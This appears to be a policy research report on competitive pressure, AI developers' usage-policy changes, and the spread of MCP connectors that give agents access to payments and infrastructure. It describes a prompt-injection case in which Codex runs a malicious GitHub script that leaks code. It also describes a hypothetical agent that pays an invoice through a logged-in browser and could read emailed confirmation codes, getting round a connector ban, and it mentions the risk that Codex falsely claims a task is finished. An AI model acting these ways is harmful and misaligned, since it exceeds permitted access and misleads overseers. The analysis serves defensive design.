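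safety level = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the result is 1 or more. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams produce a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

More information increases the risk of disaster. If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has a stronger reason to cut corners on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others until none gains by lowering it further.

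These percentages don't carry over to companies that sell or use agents. The model assumes a single prize and a disaster that ruins the outcome for everyone. In practice, several companies can sell pump software at once, and an accident at one plant leaves most of them in business. The model's more useful result is that teams cut safety even though they would lose everything they value in a disaster. Making a company pay for the damage it causes may therefore not stop it from cutting safety if losing to a rival would also be very damaging.

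In the model, teams take full precautions when *µ* is at least *e* × *n*, meaning that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Firms under competition should therefore be more likely to keep a software limit that delays each command by a millisecond than an approval step that takes an hour.

### What companies have put in writing

The clearest documented case of a company loosening a commitment because of rivals is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise of safeguards that would reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now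 separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it cited competition along with unclear capability thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that a single company might be unable to meet. It said that it had introduced its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, and it wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its concern about competition therefore rested on a forecast about rivals rather than on business it had already lost.

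The policy also deals with dangers such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI, not with payments or pumps, but it shows that a leading AI company will openly cite rivals as a reason to weaken a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment that a company won't follow.

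According to Mills, Anthropic also acknowledged in its October prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures. Mills infers that shareholder pressure could increase the conflict between advancing capabilities and developing safety measures. The prediction is reasonable, but the filing does not document any rule that Anthropic loosened for shareholders.

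Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads a more specific passage as a claim by Anthropic that it will lose to rivals unless it gets its models to improve their successors. That work requires giving models extensive access to the company's own computers, one of the systems that experts at the London session wanted to close to advanced models. The company thus gives a commercial reason for wanting a kind of access that a separation rule would forbid, though no such rule was in force.

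Employees of AI companies describe similar pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports on a petition whose signatories included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. The petition concerned the speed of AI development in general, but water companies are in the same position if each would connect a model for fear of losing customers to the others.

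Sometimes the pressure comes from a customer. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic refused. Its ban on autonomous weapons is a rule separating models from physical machinery. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the consequences of keeping it: President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

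Other changes fit the theory, but the reasons for them are less clear. Competition or better spending limits may explain why agents can now make the purchases that Mitchell and colleagues said companies were avoiding. Bengio, by contrast, explicitly cited demand as a reason for LawZero's planned agent.

None of these documents records a company giving a model control of payments or machinery because a rival had done so. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since companies have little reason to write it down. Companies may also overstate competitive pressure when they explain their decisions, because it is a more flattering motive than revenue, and because a company that hopes for regulation of its whole industry has a reason to emphasize that pressure.

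### What pushes the other way

Liability raises *s*, the company's share of the loss. In the water company example, the company would keep the model separate if it expected to pay more than 40% of the damage. That share depends on how much the company can pay. Even if courts always awarded full damages, a company worth $200 million would bear only 20% of a $1 billion loss, so it would still connect the model. A company worth $600 million would bear 60%, for an expected cost of $3 million, and would keep the model separate.

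Liability works much better for smaller losses. If the worst failure would cost $50 million, either company could pay all of it. The expected cost would then be $250,000 a year for both the company and society, so connecting the model for a gain of $2 million would be the right choice for both.

Insurance could make a company pay each year for a remote risk. An insurer that charged the water company the full expected cost of a $1 billion loss would ask for at least $5 million a year, more than the $2 million gain. But a company that can lose only $200 million has no reason to buy $1 billion of cover unless a law or a customer requires it. Insurance can even make the problem worse if the premium is the same whether or not a model can control the pumps, because the insured company then pays nothing extra for connecting one.

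Firms may be unable to buy insurance for the largest risks. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Reputation matters most to companies that market themselves as safe. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing its concern for safety, so an accident could do it more harm than the direct damage alone. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects the potential damage from a failure to increase as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. The analyst says that for investors this could mean lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs or a loss of trust among business customers.

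Concern for reputation restrains a company more when the public can tell whose model failed. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If ten similar companies shared that damage equally, the one that caused it would bear only a tenth. A careful company would also be harmed by its rivals' accidents, which makes its own care less valuable.

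Customers who insist on limits reduce *g*. If the water company bears 20% of the loss, its decision reverses when connecting would drive away customers worth more than $1 million a year. Anthropic's prospectus says customers may demand extra contractual protections because of the Pentagon dispute, so large buyers can ask for terms. Whether customers ask for a separation rule depends on what they stand to lose. A hospital that needs water all day has a better reason to ask than a household that would get a slightly lower bill.

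Liability and lost customers can together stop a company from connecting a model, even when neither would alone. Suppose liability raises the company's share of the loss to 30%, for an expected cost of $1.5 million, and connecting would drive away customers worth $0.6 million. Losing those customers cuts the gain from connecting from $2 million to $1.4 million, which is less than the expected cost, so the company keeps the model separate. But if staying separate would lose it more than $0.1 million of business to rivals with connected models, it connects.

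## How AI developers' own rules and product defaults have changed

AI developers publish many of their rules and often archive old versions, so outsiders can check how the rules have changed. The main document is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its usage policies part of each business customer's contract, so a water company that violates them is in breach. Developers also choose product defaults, which determine what a model can access until somebody changes a setting.

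### From approval before launch to monitoring afterwards

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which begins in February 2021, shows that OpenAI at first reviewed applications before they launched. It added "detailed case-by-case requirements" in March 2021 and reorganized the rules as "App Review" a year later. On October 25, 2022, it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. On November 9, it dropped the registration requirement too and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

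A reviewer who sees an application before launch can check what it connects to and reject it if it connects to machinery such as a pump. Monitoring starts only once the application is running. Pre-launch review must also have delayed many harmless products, which is a fair reason to end it, but the changelog contains no explanation of the decision and no evidence that monitoring would catch the problems that review caught.

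### How OpenAI's bans became conditions

In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules into one list. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm". Two papers on attacking AI models' safeguards, *RedAgent* (2024) and *The Plot Twist* (2025), reproduce the items under that heading, which include weapons development, "military and warfare", and "management or operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transportation, and water". Read literally, the last item barred a waterworks from letting an OpenAI model run its pumps, even if an operator approved every command.

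The rules on money were looser. OpenAI prohibited automating decisions about who qualifies for credit and giving tailored financial advice that no qualified person had reviewed. It did not specifically ban making payments or placing trades.

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI rewrote the policy. In its changelog, the company said only that the new version was "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance". The new version dropped the ban on military and warfare uses, as Biddle (2024) reported for The Intercept in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. OpenAI still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson told Biddle that a principle like "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, and declined to say whether it covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording left room for OpenAI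 to support military operations as long as its models weren't directly involved in developing weapons.

Suchman's reading has held up. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on October 29, allowed national security and intelligence uses if the company reviewed and approved them.

OpenAI also replaced its infrastructure ban with a condition. In July 2025, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users of OpenAI's web-browsing agent not to automate decisions about managing critical infrastructure "without human involvement". It also told them not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions, with no exception for human involvement. The October 2025 policy applied a similar condition to all of OpenAI's products. It prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", including critical infrastructure and "financial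 activities and credit". A waterworks could now let a model run its pumps if a person reviewed the high-stakes decisions.

The version in force since November 20, 2026 is stricter because it covers high-stakes *actions*, which OpenAI defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. A company can no longer argue, as it could under the 2025 wording, that the rule doesn't apply when its agent sends a payment or closes a valve because the agent is only following a plan and makes no decision.

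Two weaknesses remain. OpenAI doesn't define "human review", so a glance at a screen might count. An agent could also make hundreds of small pump adjustments overnight that together might leave a district without water, even though no single adjustment materially affects anyone.

The 2026 policy also restores a small part of the approval process that OpenAI ended in 2022. A company now needs OpenAI's review and approval before it gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. This matters for enforcement because such a company can stand between OpenAI and the people using its models. Companies that only build the models into their own applications are exempt, so the water company would still need no approval to launch its agent.

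OpenAI can also grant exceptions to specific partners. Each exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, which makes it harder to extend to other partners or uses. But the policy doesn't require OpenAI to set end dates for exceptions or publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how many are in effect.

### How Codex got internet access

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (May 16, 2025) describes how Codex, a coding agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, handles a task. OpenAI's software copies the user's code into a container, an isolated environment on a server, and installs any other programs the code needs. It then disconnects the container from the internet and hands control to the model. The model can edit files and run commands, but it can't contact anything outside the container.

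OpenAI relied heavily on this separation. The system card lists four risks, and the lack of a connection guards against three of them: malicious users, mistakes by the model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A model without a connection cannot flood a website with requests, wipe a remote database by accident or send the user's code to a stranger. The fourth risk is that Codex claims to have finished a task when it hasn't.

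On June 3, 18 days after the system card, OpenAI made internet access an option in Codex. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that access was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs". On the same day, OpenAI made Codex available to many more people by adding it to its $20-a-month plan.

Users who turn on internet access can allow every website, only sites they choose, or a preset list of 71 domains that programmers often need. They can also restrict the agent to types of request that normally only fetch data. OpenAI's documentation illustrates why these limits matter with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the description contains a malicious script. Codex runs the script, which sends details of the user's latest code change to an attacker.

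The preset list would stop this leak because it doesn't include the attacker's server, but the malicious instructions could still reach Codex through GitHub, which is on the list. Willison considered OpenAI's approach sensible overall but warned that any of the 71 domains might offer a way to smuggle data out.

The default still protects users who never change the setting. Once a user allows unrestricted access, protection against online prompt injection depends much more on the model's training. In OpenAI's own test, the model ignored 98% of injected instructions. If an agent resisted each of 50 independent attacks with that probability, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attacks could also be harder to resist than those in the test, some of which simply tried to make the model output "HACKED!".

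In May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* documentation still described access as off by default, and the preset list still had 71 domains. But a user could now connect a running Codex agent to the internet by changing a setting, whereas a year earlier only OpenAI could connect one.

### Anthropic's rules on machinery, money and weapons

Anthropic's infrastructure rules started looser than OpenAI's and have become stricter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited customers from using its Claude models to disrupt power grids or water treatment facilities, or to gain unauthorized access to financial markets. These rules targeted attackers. A water company could let Claude run its pumps, and the policy set no specific conditions for doing so.

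Anthropic's 2024 usage policy required a qualified professional to review advice and decisions in areas such as finance when they directly affected individuals. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) said that this requirement covered only consumer-facing uses, not dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is mostly fair, since the 2024 policy had already limited mandatory review to material for the public and decisions about individuals. The update also added a section against malicious hacking of computers, networks and infrastructure.

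The first detailed rules for machinery took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now has a category called "High-risk Physical Actions". It covers vehicles in shared spaces, machines that could crush or strike someone, hazardous energy and materials, devices that act on the human body, safety systems, and industrial processes in which a fault could injure people. When such equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval, the customer must ensure that:

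- a qualified person can observe the equipment and stop it at any time;
- the equipment stops or holds a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic is lost;
- the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, enforces any limits needed for safety, such as maximum speed or pressure.

The last requirement follows the same principle as Joo and Kim's experiment at the air-handling plant, where code outside the model checked every command. A persuasive or mistaken model cannot change a limit set outside it. The option to hold a safe state also matters for a waterworks, where stopping every pump could itself be dangerous.

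These rules don't require anyone to approve each command, and the qualified person must be able to watch the equipment but doesn't have to be watching it. They therefore allow much more autonomy than a rule requiring human approval. The policy is also somewhat unclear about infrastructure. According to a reminder in it, Anthropic's general standards prohibit "actions related to" critical infrastructure, which could seem to rule out running a waterworks at all. The standards themselves prohibit only disruption, unauthorized access and interference with military bases, so the narrower reading is probably right.

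Anthropic's policy on money is narrower than OpenAI's. It requires human review of personalized investment recommendations and credit decisions, but excludes business operations that don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual. The requirement usually wouldn't cover an agent that pays a company's suppliers or trades with the company's own money.

Anthropic's weapons rules have loosened and tightened at different times. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) quotes an early policy that prohibited customers from using Claude to design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons. The corresponding rule in the June 2024 policy didn't mention using weapons, although another rule prohibited "battlefield management applications". The November 2026 version covers software for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control,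 and prohibits mounting weapons on drones. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the new policy draws on misuse it has observed, including in weapons development.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 policies both let it negotiate restrictions with government customers that differ from its public rules, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was about a contract of this kind.

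According to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, keeping only its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on March 6 the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

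The district court and the appeals court reached different results because they ruled on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full appeals court would probably grant Anthropic's request for a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

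This is the clearest example of a developer keeping a separation rule under pressure, because Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract with the department. The case may also discourage other developers from doing the same. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A smaller developer might not be able to afford the lost business or the lawsuit.

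In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Its approach to finance resembles OpenAI's, since its generative AI policy has allowed automated decisions in finance and other high-risk areas if a human supervises them.

### Licenses for models that anyone can download

Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models looked stricter than any of these. They prohibited military uses and the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", a phrase that also appears in the safety policy reproduced in *SAFER* (2025). In November 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from the military ban.

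But Meta released the weights of these models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where Meta can't monitor it or switch it off, and can retrain it to remove refusals. If Meta discovers a breach, it can withdraw the license and sue, but the downloaded copy keeps working. Stricter terms for a new model generally don't bind people who use an old one.

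A license can still influence a company that has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect. Its effect depends on how likely the developer is to discover a breach. Suppose connecting a model is worth $2 million a year to a water company, and there is a 1% chance each year that Meta discovers the breach. The license alone would deter the company only if it expected a penalty of more than $200 million when caught.

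Downloadable models also weaken the rules for models that stay on a developer's servers. If OpenAI closes the water company's account, the company can switch to a model that nobody can take away. The threat of closing the account therefore depends mostly on the downloadable model being worse or harder to run.

### How developers enforce their policies

Developers do most of the detection of rule violations themselves. OpenAI monitors use of its services, and Anthropic's Safeguards team runs detection systems. Either company can suspend or close an account, and OpenAI lets users appeal.

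Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares Anthropic's last two policies. The company used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, but since November 2026 it can act if it suspects one. It has also added warnings and usage limits to its possible responses, so it can deal with a doubtful case without closing the account.

These powers are of little use if a developer can't recognize a breach. OpenAI might see its model call a function named `adjust_pump_speed()`. That call would have been good evidence of a violation under the 2023 ban, but it is weak evidence under the current policy, because the violation depends on whether a person at the waterworks reviewed the action. Anthropic would have similar trouble checking whether a pump's controller enforces a pressure limit. Neither company's policy provides for inspections.

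Developers may not know how militaries use their models. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know whether Claude had been used in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have violated the company's two remaining prohibitions.

The enforcement cases that the developers have publicized mostly involve other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), for example, describes how the company banned accounts that promoted a fake think tank. Its investigators could start from AI-generated social media posts, but a model that changes a pump setting leaves no such posts to find. Anthropic's October announcement cites misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Neither announcement describes action against a customer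 for letting a model run infrastructure or move money without the required human control. The public record isn't enough to tell whether customers are complying or the developers are missing violations.

### Which changes count as erosion

Judged by whether better safety evidence came before wider access, the main changes divide as follows:

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends approval and registration, 2022 | Erosion | It removed checks before launch and published no evidence that monitoring would work as well |
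| OpenAI drops its military ban, 2024 | Erosion | It called the rewrite clearer, but later allowed uses that the old wording prohibited |
| OpenAI replaces its infrastructure ban with human review, by 2025 | Erosion | Models may now run infrastructure, and the changelog cites no safety evidence |
| OpenAI lets users connect Codex to the internet, 2025 | Erosion, limited by the default | The announcement came with warnings but no new safety tests |
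| Anthropic limits mandatory review to consumer-facing uses, 2025 | Mostly clarification | The 2024 policy already had similar limits |
| OpenAI covers actions and transactions and requires approval for intermediaries, 2026 | Tightening | More uses need review, and some companies need permission |
| Anthropic adds rules for physical actions and weapons software, 2026 | Tightening | Customers must meet conditions that did not exist before |

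The judgments that rules eroded are based on what OpenAI published, and it may have had internal test results that supported some of the changes. The judgment about infrastructure is the least certain in practice, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it ever enforced the old ban. In 2023 the company wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its ban on military use, which was just as plainly worded. If OpenAI wasn't enforcing either ban, the rewrite mostly let customers do openly what they could already do without being stopped.

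## How connectors and general-purpose tools widen access

A model can gain access to thousands of new systems without any change in its developer's policy, because other people build most of the connectors. The developer usually starts by offering an interface that lets its model call outside software. Companies and hobbyists then write connectors for the interface, and users install several together. The combination may let the model do something that nobody considered when approving each connector separately.

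People could use an unofficial tool to give AI models access to Google Calendar months before Anthropic or OpenAI offered that access. Anthropic released MCP on November 25, 2024, and ten days later somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub. Stein notes that Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude only in April 2025, and that OpenAI built one into ChatGPT that August.

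Microsoft (2026) describes a finance team's agent that handles suppliers' invoices through three connectors. One holds the list of approved suppliers, another handles email, and a third, from an outside company, checks bank details against an external database. The manager in charge of the service approves the third connector without a separate security review. Each connector is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent take in text from outsiders, look up whom the company pays and write to those suppliers in the company's name.

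The number of combinations to check grows much faster than the number of connectors. Three connectors form three pairs, but 20 form 190.

### From plugins to built-in connectors

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* announced the company's first connectors on March 23, 2023. A plugin consisted mainly of a service's API and a description of what the service did and how the model could call it. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, made the first plugins.

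OpenAI put tight limits on the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which ruled out most purchases and bookings. Its code interpreter ran the model's programs on a server with no internet access. Other companies' plugins could act for the user. OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, an attacker could use plugins to send fraudulent email.

One of the twelve companies was Zapier, which links other companies' software, so approving its plugin was a much bigger decision than approving Expedia's. When OpenAI closed the plugin program, Zapier directed its users to a replacement that offered more than 20,000 searches and actions across more than 6,000 apps, all of which could appear as one entry on a list of approved connectors.

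OpenAI blocked new conversations with ChatGPT plugins on March 19, 2024, and ended existing ones on April 9. It had already introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that can also call outside services. According to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, the GPT Store opened in January 2024 with hundreds of thousands of GPTs, though a GPT doesn't have to connect to an outside service.

MCP then made connectors much easier to build. Linking ten AI applications to 100 services takes 1,000 pieces of software without a shared standard, but only 110 with one, because each application and each service needs just one piece. MCP carried actions as well as data from the start. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the standard as a way to reach "the systems where data lives", but one of the six ready-made servers it mentioned was for Puppeteer, a program that operates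 a web browser. Anthropic has since begun previewing a similar standard for agents that operate physical devices.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 10,000 active MCP servers within a year of the protocol's launch. In December 2025, the company donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation.

OpenAI adopted the standard too. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced the launch of apps that run inside a conversation on October 6, 2025, and VentureBeat reported that the developer kit was built on MCP. ChatGPT can suggest an app, so users no longer have to look for a connector. On December 17, OpenAI began accepting submissions from outside developers, whose apps must pass a review before publication. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT*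 (2025) noted that developers could at first send buyers of physical goods to an outside website or app to complete the purchase.

OpenAI never had to repeal its 2023 limits, because it released new products without them. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, can fill in and submit web forms, and Codex users can connect its code to the internet.

### How fast access has grown

The most detailed measurements come from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, whose March 2026 study covers 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and the MCP registry Smithery, and used two popular lists of servers to make sure no prominent ones were missing. Stein removed duplicates, projects with no stars and entries that weren't servers, which cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388.

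The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow or general-purpose. It also matched tools to occupations in a US government database, in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people. Stein used these ratings to estimate the stakes of each tool's work. Stein measured usage by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python. Download data covered 3,854 of the servers, with 42,498 tools.

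| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers able to make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| All public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |

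Action tools gained mainly because people downloaded more tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of all servers published. The shift in downloads was even larger among tools from registered companies, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a browser.

Servers able to make payments multiplied about 34-fold in 13 months, while public tools as a whole multiplied about 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment servers mostly grew in line with public tools overall. Finance does stand out in that its high-stakes occupations have more action tools than expected from Stein's overall pattern. Most other action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but none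 that authorize prescriptions.

These figures count installations, so a company that sets up a fresh virtual machine every hour might add 24 downloads of the same server a day. They omit connectors built into Claude or ChatGPT, which need no download. They also omit private tools, which matter most for separation rules and include whatever a bank or waterworks builds for its own systems.

Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a server has three tools that read files and seven that change them. Someone who installs it only to read files still adds three perception tools and seven action tools to the count. Part of the rise in action tools could therefore come from which tools developers bundle together.

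The labels vary in quality. Human raters agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.7 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, a level Stein calls "fair". The rise in general-purpose tools is therefore the least certain of the trends. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the much larger rise in action tools, unless the errors became much more one-sided over time.

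Newer studies show that the number of connectors kept growing. Chidambaram and colleagues counted 33,319 MCP-related projects on GitHub with some sign of serious development. New projects peaked at 4,026 in March 2026 and then declined, probably in part because the latest ones hadn't had time to meet the study's criteria. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers listed on 17 marketplaces, more than seven times as many as Stein had.

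Tang and colleagues conclude that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development, whereas Stein put 67% of tools in software and IT. Most of this gap may come from the categories, since Tang and colleagues treat infrastructure, data, security and AI as separate fields, and much of that work would fall under IT in Stein's scheme. Neither of the newer studies repeats Stein's division of tools into perception, reasoning and action, so nobody has extended that trend past February 2026.

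### Wider access without a broken rule

Growth in action tools means that more agents can change more things, but it doesn't by itself mean that anyone broke or weakened a separation rule. Servers for software and IT work made up 90% of the downloads, and a programmer who lets an agent edit files on a laptop usually has no rule against it. To find erosion, a researcher would need information that download counts don't include: which rule a particular organization had, what it connected, and what safety evidence it had beforehand.

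Much seems to depend on the decision to install a tool. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. It found that 77.2% had controls for turning servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% made the model wait for approval before a tool ran. In most of these applications, then, once somebody has enabled an action tool, the model can use it without waiting for approval.

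### A forbidden connector and an open browser

Suppose the waterworks' finance office lets an agent collect invoices from suppliers' websites. The office forbids the agent to use a banking connector, and the administrator has made sure none is installed. But the agent works in the same browser the clerk used to log in to the bank that morning, so it may be able to reach the bank account without a connector.

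The clerk tells the agent to "deal with the overdue invoices". The agent finds an unpaid bill for $8,400 and opens the bank's website. The browser automatically sends the session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies a user who has already logged in, so the bank's website treats the agent as the clerk. The agent types the supplier's account number and the amount into the transfer form, then clicks "Pay".

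The agent moved the money even though the waterworks followed its rule exactly. It used three tools, which let it open a page, type and click. All three were on the approved list, and the log will contain no banking connector.

The bank might have stopped the payment by sending a confirmation code to the clerk's phone. That check applies whether the agent pays through the connector or the browser. But if the bank emails its codes, an agent with an email connector can read the code and enter it, so two tools that look harmless separately again combine to bypass a check.

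Adding the bank's website to the blocklist would close this route but leave others. The agent could pay through the accounting software, if it is linked to the bank, or at a supplier's online checkout where the clerk has saved a card. The administrator would have to think of every website that can move the waterworks' money and keep the list current.

Banning even a narrow tool by name rarely works. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that send email through Gmail, with names such as `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. By their count, 98.5% of tools have at least one alternative that does the same job, and 74.1% have at least 20. These figures are somewhat too high, because only about 85% of the pairs they checked were comparable, but banning one named tool would still usually leave a substitute.

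A list of *permitted* tools avoids this problem, since anything not on it stays blocked. But a tool can change after it is approved. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) describes servers in the first version of MCP as programs that the Claude desktop app ran on the user's own computer. A server can now also run on its maker's machines, and the maker can change what the server does without the user installing anything.

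In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured such changes in the official MCP registry as of August 2026. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6% of the servers, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Most of these servers had changed their description, which may only have improved the wording. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

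The registry also does not record which tools each version of a server offers. If an administrator approved a server with two read-only tools and it later added a third that makes payments, the administrator could not find this out from the registry. The administrator's own software could detect the change by saving the tool definitions at approval and blocking the server if they change. It would still miss a change to a tool's code if the definition stayed the same.

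### What a rule about effects would need

A rule that covered the clerk's browser would have to be defined by the result, forbidding the agent from causing money to leave the waterworks' accounts, whichever tools it uses. This is harder to write than a list because someone must decide which indirect causes count. Preparing a transfer that the clerk then checks and sends is probably fine. Changing a supplier's account number in the accounting software, so that the clerk's next payment goes to the wrong place, should be forbidden even though the agent never opens the bank's website.

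The rule also has to be enforced at a point that every route passes through, which for a transfer is the bank. The waterworks could give the agent its own bank login that can view accounts but not make payments, and a separate browser with none of the clerk's sessions or saved cards. The bank would then refuse a transfer whether the agent tried to make it through a connector, a browser or a program it had written.

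For this to work, the bank must be able to tell the agent from the clerk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that merchants and host websites may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Stein notes that agents are hard to distinguish from people in environments built for people, and mentions proposals to give agents IDs. Stein also suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers. Without measures like these, an agent using a person's session has all of that person's permissions.

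Finally, someone has to check the actual effects. The waterworks could compare its bank statement with a record of the payments the clerk authorized. This would reveal the $8,400 transfer, which looked like ordinary browsing in the tool log.

Some effects cannot be blocked at a single point. An agent with only an email account could order ten tons of water treatment chemicals for a waterworks, and the bank would learn of the debt only when someone paid the invoice. A rule against committing the waterworks to pay would therefore need further controls, such as an agreement with suppliers that only numbered purchase orders are valid.

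Lists of tools are still worth keeping because an auditor can compare one with the installed software in minutes. But what a browser can do depends on the websites it can reach and the accounts it is logged in to, so an auditor learns little from its entry on the list without that information.

### Tools that agents write

When Anthropic launched MCP, it advertised that its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "adept at quickly building MCP server implementations". Stein looked for signs of such help in the servers' development histories, such as a code change that credits an AI agent as co-author. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Over the whole period, 28% of servers showed signs of AI help, and these servers held 36% of the tools. About 69% of the AI-assisted servers involved Claude.

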